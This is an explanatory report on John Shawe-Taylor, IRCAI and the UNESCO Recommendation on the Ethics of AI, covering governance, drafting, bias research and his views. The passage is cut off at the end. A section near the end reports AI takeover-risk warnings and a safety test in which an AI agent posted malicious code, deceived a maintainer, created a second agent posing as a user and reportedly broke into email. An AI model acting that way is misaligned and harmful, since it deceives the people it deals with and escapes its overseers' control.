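# John Shawe-Taylor on international AI governance and the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

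## Shawe-Taylor, IRCAI and the UNESCO Recommendation

John Shawe-Taylor, born in Cheltenham in 1953, is a professor of machine learning at University College London (UCL). Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs find patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. His main field is statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a program trained on a limited sample will perform on new data. He also helped to develop kernel methods, which let simple algorithms find complicated patterns by measuring the similarity between pairs of examples. His two textbooks on them with Nello Cristianini, published in 2000 and 2004, became standard works. He has also spent much of his career organising research. According to Orbicom (2022), a network of university chairs in communication, he coordinated the European NeuroCOLT projects on machine learning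 and then the scientific work of PASCAL, an EU-funded network with 57 partners. He headed UCL's computer science department from 2010 to 2019.

Shawe-Taylor has led the UNESCO Chair in Artificial Intelligence at UCL since 2018. UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and a UNESCO Chair is a university post and team that it recognises for work on a theme. The UK National Commission for UNESCO describes this one as a group of researchers across UCL working on ethical AI, policy and education. Shawe-Taylor also directs the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) in Ljubljana, whose *Team* page still listed him as its head in late November 2026. The latest confirmation that he holds the Chair is from July 2026, when Orbicom named him as chairholder. Wayne Holmes of IRCAI and Kyungmee Lee of Seoul National University hold a separate, newer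 UNESCO Chair in the ethics of AI and education.

Both posts link Shawe-Taylor closely to UNESCO, but neither makes him part of the organisation. Neither a UNESCO Chair nor a centre like IRCAI speaks for UNESCO, so Shawe-Taylor's statements represent his own views and IRCAI's publications represent the centre's, even when they carry UNESCO's logo.

### IRCAI's standing, money and purpose

IRCAI is a Category 2 centre, an institute that works under UNESCO's auspices by agreement with a host state. UNESCO's strategy for such centres (2016) describes them as "legally outside the Organization", with autonomy in law and in their daily work. A government proposes a centre, and UNESCO checks whether the plan is feasible. The Executive Board then makes a recommendation to the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, which decides whether to approve the centre.

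Slovenia's education ministry proposed IRCAI in 2018, a year after the country hosted a world congress on open educational resources, according to GOV.SI's *Signing of the agreement to establish an International AI Research Centre*. UNESCO sent a technical mission in January 2019, and its General Conference unanimously approved the centre on 26 November 2019 (UNESCO, 2019). The UK National Commission for UNESCO also credits the UCL Chair with helping to establish IRCAI.

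The Slovenian minister and a UNESCO assistant director-general signed the agreement in Paris on 5 March 2020. It entered into force on 1 October 2020, which IRCAI (2020) gives as the start of its formal existence, although its staff were already working by then. IRCAI held its public launch online on 29 and 30 March 2021. More than 1,000 people from over 50 countries registered, according to GOV.SI's *The launch event of IRCAI* (2021).

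The agreement is the best source on who runs the centre. Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list, printed it in full with the ratifying law, *Zakon o ratifikaciji Sporazuma med Vlado Republike Slovenije in Organizacijo Združenih narodov* (2020). Under Article 4 the centre is independent of UNESCO, and under Article 11 UNESCO is not legally responsible for what the centre does or fails to do. IRCAI may add "under the auspices of UNESCO" after its name.

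A governing board approves the centre's programmes, yearly work plan and staffing, and examines the director's annual reports. It has up to nine seats. Five go to Slovenian bodies: the government, the national commission for UNESCO, the Jožef Stefan Institute (the research institute that houses the centre) and two universities. UNESCO's Director-General has one representative, and up to three other member states can take the remaining seats. With one seat, UNESCO is far from controlling the board. It has more influence through its power to evaluate the centre at any time and to end the agreement with 30 days' notice, though Slovenia can also end the agreement on the same terms.

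The documents differ slightly on funding. Article 9 requires Slovenia to provide all the resources the centre needs for its administration and proper functioning, including premises and administrative staff. UNESCO promises no funds but may lend experts and staff. Yet IRCAI described itself in 2020 as only partly funded directly by Slovenia. Perhaps the state covers the running costs and outside projects pay for much of the rest, but neither document gives a breakdown.

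The first agreement ran for six years, so it would have lapsed around October 2026. The programme for IRCAI's anniversary event in May included a talk on the centre's successful UNESCO evaluation and its renewal as a Category 2 centre (IRCAI, 2026). At the event, the Jožef Stefan Institute's director, Leon Cizelj, spoke of an extension for another eight years (IRCAI, 2026).

Article 6 of the agreement sets eight objectives. One is to develop open solutions that help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals for 2030 that UN member states adopted in 2015. The article lists eight of these goals, including education, gender equality and climate action. Other objectives include research, removing gender bias from AI, and cooperation between countries, with special attention to Africa. Several of the objectives amount to capacity building, which means giving countries the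 training, data, computers and institutions they need to develop and govern AI themselves.

Two items on the list concern governance. IRCAI is to give member states policy support on the technical, legal, social and ethical problems of AI, and to encourage wide participation in decisions about it. It has no power to set rules or inspect anyone. It reaches governments through national contact points, who are officials and academics in more than 30 countries. An earlier version of IRCAI's *Team* page lists them by name.

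### What the Recommendation contains

The General Conference session that approved IRCAI in November 2019 also instructed UNESCO's Director-General to prepare an international text on the ethics of AI. Drafting took two years and included regional consultations in which IRCAI took part. On 23 November 2021, the next General Conference adopted UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which has 141 numbered paragraphs.

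The Recommendation is soft law: states agree to its norms, but no court or agency can enforce them. Member states are to apply it "on a voluntary basis". Much of what they agreed to do, however, is make binding rules at home. They should enact strong enforcement mechanisms for harm that AI systems cause, clarify who is liable, and require public authorities to monitor the systems they use. The Recommendation's force in each country therefore depends on the national legislature.

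The UNESCO Recommendation does not give a single definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would have to change with the technology. Instead, it describes AI systems as systems that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. It covers their whole life cycle, from research and financing to disassembly.

Four values form the foundation:

- human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity
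- a flourishing environment and ecosystems
- diversity and inclusiveness
- peaceful, just and interconnected societies

Ten principles turn these values into more specific guidance. The first, proportionality and "do no harm", limits the use of AI to what a legitimate aim requires. The others are safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight and determination; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; and governance that includes many parties and adapts over time. The Recommendation anticipates conflicts between these principles. More transparency, for instance, can reduce privacy or security. It calls for such conflicts to be assessed in context, in a way that must respect human rights, and does not rank the principles.

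Trustworthy AI is AI that people have good reason to rely on because it is, for example, fair, explainable, secure and accountable. In the Recommendation, trustworthiness results from putting the ten principles into practice and is not a separate principle. It requires monitoring throughout a system's life.

The Recommendation's provisions on human oversight come nearest to what Shawe-Taylor calls human-centred AI, which empowers people and does not replace or direct them. States should ensure that a person or an existing legal entity can always be held responsible for any stage of an AI system's life. People may hand over control in limited contexts for efficacy, but they keep the decision to do so and the final responsibility. AI systems should not receive legal personality. A human should make the final determination when a decision is hard to reverse or may involve life and death. Life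 and death decisions should not pass to AI systems "as a rule", which leaves some room for exceptions.

The document's best-known sentence, in paragraph 26, has no such qualifier: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring usually means rating people by their behaviour and treating them better or worse according to the score. The paragraph defines neither practice and the Recommendation is voluntary, so a government that watches its population on a large scale can call the programme policing or public security and still profess support for the Recommendation.

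The longest part of the document applies the principles to eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. Some quite specific provisions state that doctors and other humans should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, and that users should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine, and to refuse to deal with a machine.

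Under the Recommendation's provisions on international cooperation, states should contribute expertise, funding, data and infrastructure to AI for development, and should promote research centres and networks in which researchers from poorer countries can lead. They should also ensure that those countries take an active part in international discussions of AI governance, for instance by funding their participation. The reason is the principle of fairness, under which the most technologically advanced countries have "a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced".

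The Recommendation's reporting requirements are light. States should monitor and evaluate their policies on AI ethics "credibly and transparently", using quantitative and qualitative evidence, and should involve vulnerable people. They "may wish to consider" a national ethics commission or an observatory. The chapter on monitoring sets no deadline, common reporting format or penalty. UNESCO members do have a general duty to report on what they have done about its recommendations, under Article VIII of its constitution.

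### The two tools

UNESCO's members knew that many of them lacked both the laws and the specialists to carry all this out. So in the Recommendation they gave UNESCO the task of developing two tools, a readiness assessment for countries and an ethical impact assessment for individual AI systems. UNESCO launched both on 13 December 2022 in Prague, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI.

The UNESCO Recommendation calls for ethical impact assessments of particular AI systems. If a system may endanger human rights, its developers should test it broadly, in real-world conditions if necessary, before putting it on the market. The assessment should cover effects on human rights, especially those of marginalised people, and on labour and the environment. It should also provide for outside review and, where appropriate, be open to the public. Before any of this, public authorities should decide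 whether to use AI for the task at all. If their own assessment shows that a system would violate human rights obligations, they should prohibit its use.

The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a structured questionnaire about a country, written by UNESCO staff with guidance from a group of outside experts. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* sets out its five dimensions: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technological and infrastructural. Each is divided into indicators, some numerical and some descriptive. UNESCO and the country work together to produce a national report on what is in place and what is missing. A recent example, the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), credits the country with work on data protection and cybersecurity laws and notes that it still has no finished national AI strategy.

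Fifty countries were working with UNESCO on the assessment in 2023, according to IT Edge News' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* (2023). The total in late 2026 is probably higher, since some countries have started only recently. Kazakhstan launched its assessment in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). The figure counts governments that have agreed to examine themselves, not those that have changed a law or withdrawn a system as a result.

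## What IRCAI did for the Recommendation

IRCAI's documented part in making the Recommendation was small and came early. In July 2020 it hosted a three-day online meeting for eastern European states on a first version of the text, and it then helped summarise comments from other regions. A group of outside experts wrote the first version, and governments later amended it heavily. There is only weak evidence for the larger role that some later accounts, including IRCAI's own, suggest.

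### From the first version to adoption

Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group in March 2020. It had 24 independent members from all of UNESCO's regions, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, chaired the group, as Engineering News reported in *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. The experts started from UNESCO's background paper *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), which set out possible values, principles and policy actions. IRCAI appears in it as an example of the centres and university chairs in UNESCO's AI network.

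The group worked online because of the pandemic. It finished a first version in May after six weeks, and UNESCO (2020) released it with a note that the text did not necessarily represent the views of member states.

UNESCO collected comments from June to August 2020. More than 800 people and organisations responded online. More than 500 people took part in regional and subregional meetings, which UNESCO organised with host countries and institutions. IRCAI's consultation was one of the regional meetings. About 500 more people joined workshops that partner organisations held. Together, these produced more than 50,000 comments, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

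The experts finished revising their text in early September, and UNESCO sent it to member states, which had until the end of the year to comment. Forty-eight commented, and UNESCO's staff spent January and February 2021 incorporating their comments.

Governments then took over the text. Their technical and legal experts met online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June 2021, with 102 states represented. The first session covered so little of the text that the chair arranged three weeks of further talks before the second. Delegates from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours going through over 300 amendments to about 100 paragraphs.

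Delegates made some important changes to the text. According to the UNESCO rapporteur, they stopped describing access to information and being informed about algorithmic processing as rights, but still described privacy as one. They also kept the rule that AI systems should not have legal personality, although Japan thought it too early to close that discussion.

Russia objected to the two assessment tools, arguing that evaluation was not UNESCO's job, and wanted UNESCO to provide them only on request. Many states disagreed, but delegates had already added "interested Member States" to one of the relevant paragraphs, which they took to mean that UNESCO would work only with governments that wanted its help.

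The second session ended with an agreed text, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and the General Conference adopted the Recommendation that November. IRCAI claims no part in these negotiations. Its *AI and Ethics*, an undated account of the centre's work in the field, mentions only the consultation stage.

### The consultation of July 2020

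The consultation took place from 27 to 29 July 2020, two months before IRCAI formally existed. STA, the Slovenian Press Agency, described it as the centre's first cooperation with UNESCO. IRCAI organised the event with Slovenia's education ministry, the Slovenian national commission for UNESCO and UNESCO's headquarters.

The meeting was for UNESCO's electoral Group II, whose 23 members include the Baltic states, Poland, Ukraine, Russia, the western Balkans and the three countries of the South Caucasus. The invitation, on IRCAI's event page *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, is in the names of the Slovenian education minister, Simona Kustec, and Shawe-Taylor, then IRCAI's acting director. They hoped for a "truly global and inclusive" Recommendation that would reflect different cultural values, address regional concerns and ensure that AI supports the SDGs. Because this was a joint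 letter of welcome, it is weak evidence of what Shawe-Taylor himself wanted from the text.

He was scheduled to speak briefly twice, to give a welcome on the first morning and to summarise the first day's discussion on the second. Members of the expert group presented the draft. Ruttkamp-Bloem was to introduce the main issues, and four colleagues, Luka Omladič, Irena Nesterova, Robert Kroplewski and Maxim Fedorov, were to introduce the chapters on its aims, objectives and scope. An open discussion followed.

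On the second day the participants split into three working groups, which had two hours to examine the text. A team of three moderated each group and took notes. The team members included Omladič, the holders of three other UNESCO Chairs, officials from the Slovenian ministry, a student, and Gregor Strojin, who chaired the Council of Europe's committee on AI. The teams then compiled their reports in closed sessions and presented them to everyone on the last day.

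The number of countries that took part is not quite clear. In her address for IRCAI's public launch on 29 March (*Video address by Audrey Azoulay, the Director-General of UNESCO*, 2021), Azoulay said that the centre had led a consultation of 17 countries. IRCAI lists 23 states in the group. STA reported that UNESCO had invited 23 countries besides Slovenia, but its list has only 22, which again makes 23 with Slovenia. Probably 17 of the 23 sent someone.

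A larger discrepancy concerns what IRCAI analysed. Azoulay spoke of one regional consultation and of "analysing contributions", without saying whose. The launch programme, published by IRCAI (2021), lists a talk by Neil Butcher, an IRCAI affiliate, on an analysis of six regional consultations. Both descriptions fit IRCAI's account of its role, which was to host one regional consultation, prepare the report, and "help to synthesise the feedback from other regional consultations". IRCAI therefore ran one meeting and worked on the results of six, though the word "help" suggests that others shared the work of synthesis.

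The abstract of Butcher's talk, IRCAI's *Analysis of 6 Regional Consultations on the UNESCO Recommendation* (2021), goes further and describes an analysis of feedback from "all UNESCO Member States". This is hard to believe if it means all 193 states gave their views. Azoulay's account of IRCAI's own meeting mentions only 17 countries, and only 48 states sent written comments on the next draft. IRCAI may have meant that the six consultations were open to every member state.

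In describing the analysis, IRCAI does not say how the analysts sorted the comments, which changes the participants asked for, or where regions disagreed. IRCAI's *Library* lists a report on the regional consultation in an opinion series from 2020, with a notice that the views are the authors' own and not the centre's. An opinion series is an odd place for a record of what states said, and the report may be more of an essay. At the launch, IRCAI described one work in the series as a study of whether AI raises ethical questions of a unique kind. The only other title the *Library* lists in the series concerns an AI learning companion, so that description may refer to the consultation report.

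### Claims of influence

Azoulay gave the strongest endorsement, saying at IRCAI's launch that the centre had made "decisive contributions" to the Recommendation. The occasion encouraged generous words, since she was speaking in front of the president of the country that funds the centre, and the only contributions she specified were the consultation and the analysis. She also called the draft "finalized" a month before governments began to amend it.

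IRCAI's *Event Report* (2021), which includes a press text ready for publication, says she explained the important role that IRCAI played "in drafting" the Recommendation, but her speech does not credit the centre with any drafting. Collecting and summarising comments can still influence a text, because drafters with 50,000 comments and a few weeks to revise must rely on summaries. This would influence which points the experts noticed, but the experts decided what to write.

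IRCAI has claimed a seat on UNESCO's expert group for the Recommendation, which would be a much more direct form of influence. Its slides for a training school in Trieste, *AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), list the centre as a member. The slide links to UNESCO's announcement of the drafting group, so IRCAI does not seem to mean a later committee. It does not name anyone as the holder of the seat.

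There are reasons to doubt the claim as it stands. UNESCO appointed the members as independent experts, so IRCAI itself could not have held a seat, though someone connected with it could have. The July 2020 programme identifies five of the 24 members, none of them as belonging to IRCAI. The nearest candidate is Omladič, a Slovenian academic who helped to run one of the working groups, but IRCAI listed him in the programme under the University of Ljubljana and UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science. One of the other 19 members may have had a tie to the centre. Shawe-Taylor appears in the programme only as IRCAI's acting director. IRCAI does not mention a seat on the drafting group in *AI and Ethics*, where it would have been the centre's best credential.

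The UK National Commission for UNESCO similarly credits the UNESCO Chair at UCL, and Shawe-Taylor personally, with contributing to the Recommendation, but it cites no draft, submission or provision. The three publications it lists as resources are about AI in education and bias against women in language models. Shawe-Taylor leads both the Chair and IRCAI, so the commission may be counting the July consultation as the Chair's work, although he took part in it as IRCAI's director.

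No provision of the Recommendation can be traced to Shawe-Taylor or to IRCAI on this evidence. The origins of some passages are on record. When the United Kingdom asked for the source of paragraph 23, on living in peaceful and interconnected societies, the answer was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are human through other people. The UNESCO rapporteur also names the philosophers. Tracing a passage to IRCAI would require finding a proposal in its consultation report that is missing from the May 2020 version but present in the September draft. Even a match would be weak proof, since other people could easily have proposed the same thing among the 50,000 comments.

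### Putting the Recommendation to use

IRCAI planned a practical application of the Recommendation before it was adopted. At the March 2021 launch, Blaž Zupan presented work with the University of Ljubljana on Orange, a program for machine learning and data mining. Its users, who include students and experienced analysts, can build an analysis visually or write Python scripts. According to IRCAI, the plan was to design new features with "ethical components" based on the Recommendation.

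Teaching software is a sensible place for this, because students could learn to check data for bias while they learn to analyse it. But IRCAI did not specify the features or which principles they would put into practice, and the text was still a draft. The launch programme is evidence of a plan and some early work, but it does not show whether the features ever reached users.

The clearest result after adoption is a brochure for general readers, which the UNESCO commissions of Germany, the Netherlands and Slovenia published with IRCAI's support. IRCAI announced it in July 2023 in *The UNESCO Recommendation on The Ethics of AI* (2023). The brochure condenses the Recommendation into ten key demands and covers five areas in more detail: health, culture, gender, education and research, and the environment. It uses simple examples, such as translation software that may turn the English "the doctor"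 into a male doctor, or a company in a male-dominated industry that may reproduce its bias against women if it trains a hiring system on old CVs.

The brochure first appeared in English and German. In August 2023 IRCAI (2023) released the original design file, which made it easier for others to produce their own editions. The Slovenian edition, *UNESCO Priporočilo o etiki umetne inteligence* (2024), has the fullest credits. It comes from the UNESCO commissions of Germany, the Netherlands and Slovenia, and IRCAI designed it and published it jointly with the Slovenian commission. Its five editors included Davor Orlič, IRCAI's chief operating officer, but not Shawe-Taylor. UNESCO (2024) also has a Polish edition from July 2024.

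The Slovenian edition makes the Recommendation sound stronger than it is. It introduces the text as a legal document ensuring that every organisation, company or individual developing or deploying AI does so ethically and in line with human rights, which a voluntary text cannot do. The Polish edition presents this only as the aim. The Slovenian brochure does explain later that governments still have to turn the framework into national policy and law, with help from companies and civil society.

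IRCAI says UNESCO also asked it to support an expert group on implementing the Recommendation, but does not describe the support. On the same page, IRCAI proposes its own ethics working group and presents Vanessa Nurock, a philosopher who took part in the July 2020 consultation, in connection with it. The group would advise on building ethics into AI systems from the design stage and oversee all of IRCAI's projects, partnerships and funding bids. One stated purpose is to keep IRCAI from "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to make questionable work look respectable. This would apply the Recommendation's ideas to IRCAI's own conduct, but the page lists no project that the group has changed or stopped.

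The 2025 slides also include a programme to check whether algorithms and data management are ethical, but give no example of an algorithm that has gone through it. IRCAI's more recent activity has been largely events and publicity. It publicised the proceedings of UNESCO's 2025 ethics forum in *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum*, and its news list for 2026 includes that year's forum and a tutorial on human oversight of software that uses AI. The tutorial could make human oversight, a principle of the Recommendation, more familiar to the people who build such software.

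## Shawe-Taylor on human-centred and trustworthy AI

Shawe-Taylor's fullest known account of what AI should do for people is an August 2019 interview with Synced, an AI news site. By then he had held the UNESCO Chair for about a year, and IRCAI did not yet exist. The interview, *Humans Don't Realize How Biased They Are*, is an edited transcript of fairly short answers, so it gives his opinions with only some of the reasoning behind them.

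### Human-centred AI and work

When Synced asked him to define human-centred AI, Shawe-Taylor said that AI should empower people. He objected to systems that make the decisions while people relax, saying "this isn't giving humans a fulfilling life, it's giving them boredom". He wanted AI to make life more interesting and help people do what they already want to do.

A system could make excellent decisions, harm nobody and still fail this standard if it left its users with nothing worthwhile to do. Shawe-Taylor also did not want people to become like robots, directed by real ones. He gave no example, but a warehouse worker who takes instructions from a headset all day is probably one.

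One objection is that people are often glad to hand over decisions, such as sorting their junk mail. Shawe-Taylor could reply that delegating such tasks frees people for things they care about, but he did not explain how to tell that kind of delegation from the kind that leaves them bored.

Synced also asked about job losses. He answered that if someone replaces your job with a more interesting one and gives you the training and resources to do it, everybody wins. The difficulty is how quickly people can learn new skills and how quickly new jobs can appear. He urged people to think beyond the human tasks that AI might take over and to look for things that people and AI can only do together.

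He did not say who should pay for the retraining, or what should happen if old jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. His answer also depends on people still adding something to the joint work. That was a safe assumption in 2019, but it needs more defence now that AI agents can carry out long tasks alone.

He has been most specific about AI's benefits when discussing education. He told Synced that even in the most advanced education systems, people do not really know how to excite students, and that AI might work out what it takes for someone to understand a new idea. Learning could then continue throughout life instead of stopping at a certificate, and his answer on jobs also depends on this. One of his projects, X5gon, uses AI to find teaching videos and documents that suit a learner's goal.

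His later statements are few and brief. The UK National Commission for UNESCO's page *Chair on Artificial Intelligence at University College London*, which lists his work up to 2020, quotes him twice without giving dates. In one quotation he calls education his "blue sky project". In the other he praises Humane AI, a European research initiative, for placing people at the centre of research and development, and says UNESCO can help promote this agenda.

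According to AI-on-Demand Platform's *John Shawe-Taylor* (2024), he gave another interview about the initiative in November 2024, in which he talked about using Europe's cultural diversity, creating a collaborative set of experiences and bringing communities together. This fits what he said in 2019. But neither the quotations nor the platform's one-sentence summary mentions jobs or boredom, so they don't show whether he would answer those questions differently today.

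### Bias, reliability and data protection

Shawe-Taylor did not use the word "trustworthy" in the Synced interview, though he discussed several things that make AI trustworthy.

Synced asked whether progress in deep learning would overcome problems such as bias, or whether they were inherent in the models. Shawe-Taylor expected new approaches from within machine learning, but thought "solving" was probably too strong a word for what they would achieve, because the problems reflect our own. He said that people do not realise how biased they are until they see an AI system reproduce the same bias.

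The hiring software in the brochure that IRCAI supported illustrates this. Managers may sincerely believe that they choose on merit. A program trained on their past choices can usefully show them a pattern they had missed, but only after it has rejected women.

Human prejudice is only part of the explanation. A model can also do badly for a group because the data contain few examples of it. Shawe-Taylor made a related point in the same interview when he said that existing datasets reflect a Western way of seeing things. His UNESCO Chair has since taken up the subject. Orbicom's *UNESCO Chair in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists "rigorous analysis of fairness" among the work that he and his co-chair, María Pérez-Ortiz, do at UCL.

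He discussed reliability as a theorist. Early in his career, neural networks had seemed limited because researchers did not understand them or their training well enough to rely on them in practice. He thought theory again needed to catch up and explain when and why deep learning works well and when it is less robust. So he would base trust largely on understanding how a system behaves. The Recommendation relies more on monitoring systems and holding someone responsible for them, which is possible even when nobody fully understands them.

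Synced then raised the concern that Europe's AI rules and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, could hurt innovation. "I don't think so," he replied. He accepted that the law had drawbacks and that some businesses might find it restrictive, but he saw this as more of a business problem than a research problem. The GDPR, he said, was also driving a lot of research into how to handle privacy and build systems that work within the law's limits.

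This is a reasonable point about research, but it does not answer the question about innovation, because a law can create work for privacy researchers and still stop a small company from launching a product. He gave no figures for either effect. He was also speaking only about the GDPR. The EU adopted its AI Act five years later, so his view of that law cannot be inferred from the interview.

Shawe-Taylor thought that interest in ethics was very high in Europe, perhaps higher than in China or America. He linked this interest to work on bias and on systems that can explain themselves. He said the humane AI initiative also combines learning from data with reasoning from logical statements. That could help with explanation, because a person can check a chain of logical steps more easily than millions of numbers in a neural network.

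### The 2024 study of bias against women and girls

Shawe-Taylor is third of 19 listed authors on one substantial study of these problems, *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (Van Niekerk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2024), which IRCAI and UNESCO released for International Women's Day in March 2024. It looked for bias in three large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. GCG, an AI governance group that contributed to the study, says that IRCAI led it. No public account describes which parts Shawe-Taylor worked on, and IRCAI's announcement does not quote him.

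IRCAI held a public consultation on gender and AI beforehand. In its invitation, it called bias "a major roadblock to the safe deployment of AI", so it was using "safe" to include fair treatment.

The models were Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, the last of which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. The researchers examined which words the models associated with men's and women's names, and what the models wrote about different kinds of people. Women's names were linked with "home", "family" and "children", and men's with "business", "salary" and "career". The models gave men jobs such as teacher, lawyer and doctor, but frequently made women cooks, domestic servants or prostitutes, according to NDTV's *AI Tools By OpenAI, Meta Show Sexist Stereotypes, Says UNESCO*. Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024) reported that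 one model put women in domestic roles four times as often as men. The models also portrayed gay people negatively and produced cultural stereotypes, according to IRCAI's *New Report Highlights Urgent Need for Addressing Gender Bias in AI Systems* (2024).

The fourfold difference comes from one model and does not show how often that model wrote about domestic work. Women also do more domestic work than men in real life, so the gap may partly reflect real inequality and partly exaggerate it. A stereotype in a story does not by itself show how a model would treat a real job applicant.

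All three models showed bias, but GPT-3.5 showed less than the other two. OpenAI had used people's ratings of answers to train GPT-3.5 but not GPT-2, which may explain some of the improvement between them. If so, it supports Shawe-Taylor's view that researchers can address bias without quite solving it.

IRCAI's summary of the recommendations is fairly general. Governments and companies should set up frameworks for fairness and accountability, collect training data equitably and make algorithms transparent. Companies should study how AI affects different groups of people, and the public should learn enough to question what AI produces.

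These results are now historical, because all three models are long out of date. Before the UN's July 2026 meeting on AI governance, UN Women's *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* cited a study in which 44% of 133 AI systems showed gender bias. But UN Women's *Artificial intelligence and gender equality* had already given that figure in June 2024, crediting the Berkeley Haas business school, so it cannot show how biased the models of 2026 are. Finding out how much has changed would require running the 2024 tests again on current models.

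### His priorities and the Recommendation's principles

Shawe-Taylor has published no known commentary on the Recommendation's ten principles. The nearest substitute is to compare them with his own remarks, most of which he made two years before UNESCO adopted the text. Matches and gaps between the two therefore do not show whether he endorses or objects to a principle.

| Principle in the Recommendation | What Shawe-Taylor has said |
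| --- | --- |
| Proportionality and "do no harm" | No known statement |
| Safety and security | Theory should explain when deep learning is less robust; nothing known on security |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | AI reveals people's own biases; "solving" them is too strong a word |
| Sustainability | AI could help with climate change and water supply; nothing known on AI's own environmental cost |
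| Privacy and data protection | The GDPR drives useful research |
| Human oversight and determination | AI should serve people, and should not decide while they relax |
| Transparency and explainability | Europe has a strong interest in explainable systems; researchers need methods they understand better |
| Responsibility and accountability | No known statement |
| Awareness and literacy | AI can improve education, and people in Africa need training in AI |
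| Governance that includes many parties and adapts | UNESCO can help to bring together and promote a human-centred agenda |

Shawe-Taylor and the Recommendation seem to agree most closely on human oversight, but for different reasons. The Recommendation keeps people in charge so that someone remains responsible and rights stay protected, while Shawe-Taylor wants them in charge because he thinks a life without decisions is dull. If a doctor spends the day approving an AI system's diagnoses but really does make the final decision, the arrangement meets the Recommendation's requirement. It could still be a bad one by Shawe-Taylor's standard, because the doctor may have become a bored assistant to the machine. Software that doctors love using would satisfy him on this point even if nobody knew who was liable for its mistakes.

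Accountability is the largest gap in Shawe-Taylor's interview with Synced. It is central to the Recommendation and to most proposals for governing AI, but he did not discuss liability, audits or penalties, and the interviewer did not ask about them.

It is also unclear which of these matters Shawe-Taylor would put first. He called empowerment "the key" to human-centred AI, but he used the same phrase about the speed of retraining and about changing how people learn. The UK National Commission for UNESCO names bias, environmental sustainability and gender equality as critical issues for the Chair, but that list describes the team's work rather than his own ranking.

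### Should loss of control come first?

Some leading researchers think the most urgent problem is instead that people may lose control of advanced AI altogether. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, made this case in Toronto in November 2026. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are two very different things. Training a system to give answers that people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended. People may also be unable to supervise a system much more intelligent than they are, which Hinton compared to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

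Hinton told Channel 4 News the following week that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and that people were not putting nearly enough effort into preventing it. He said a superintelligent system could easily get rid of people if it saw them as an obstacle. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, adds that Hinton thinks AI is close to being able to develop its own successors without human help, and wants to slow everything down.

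Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, spoke alongside Hinton in Toronto and called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". He described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The agent hid this from the code's maintainer and created a second agent that posed as a user to make the request look reasonable. Field reports that the first agent also broke into the maintainer's email. The test shows that a current system can treat a person as an obstacle and deceive them to get past, though it is not evidence of a wish for power, because the agent was pursuing a task that people had set it.

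In these reports Hinton does not compare loss of control with bias or unemployment. The argument for putting loss of control first depends on the further point that nobody can reverse an extinction, whereas a company can withdraw a biased hiring program and compensate the people it rejected. If the danger is also only a few years away, work on it cannot wait until researchers have dealt with bias.

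One serious reply is that bias already affects people, while estimates of the chance of a takeover are judgements that experts dispute. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models were overrated and heading for a dead end, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. That argument looks weaker after cases like the one Christiano described. A better reply is that governments can work on both bias and takeover risk. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists mass unemployment and human rights violations among the dangers of AI, and warns that meaningful human control will become harder to exert. Testing before release and independent oversight would help with all of these. Still, researchers and money are limited, and a study of stereotypes in stories does little to reveal whether an agent will deceive its supervisors.

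Shawe-Taylor's definition of human-centred AI already rules out an AI takeover, since a takeover would completely disempower people. But he told Synced that people need to design AI that empowers them, which assumes that they can. Hinton claims that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system stay in anyone's service. If Hinton is right, that problem must be solved before such systems can do what Shawe-Taylor hopes.

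Shawe-Taylor has made no known public statement on loss of control or extinction, but his silence is not a sign that he disagrees with Hinton. Synced did not ask him about either in 2019, when GPT-2 was new and far fewer people in the field discussed such risks publicly.

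## Shawe-Taylor on cooperation between countries

Shawe-Taylor mostly describes international cooperation as researchers sharing methods, data and training, rather than governments negotiating rules. He gave his reasons in two interviews in 2019, before IRCAI existed. His speeches as its director have been short, and the parts that IRCAI has published mostly describe the centre's work rather than argue for a position.

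### Speeches for IRCAI

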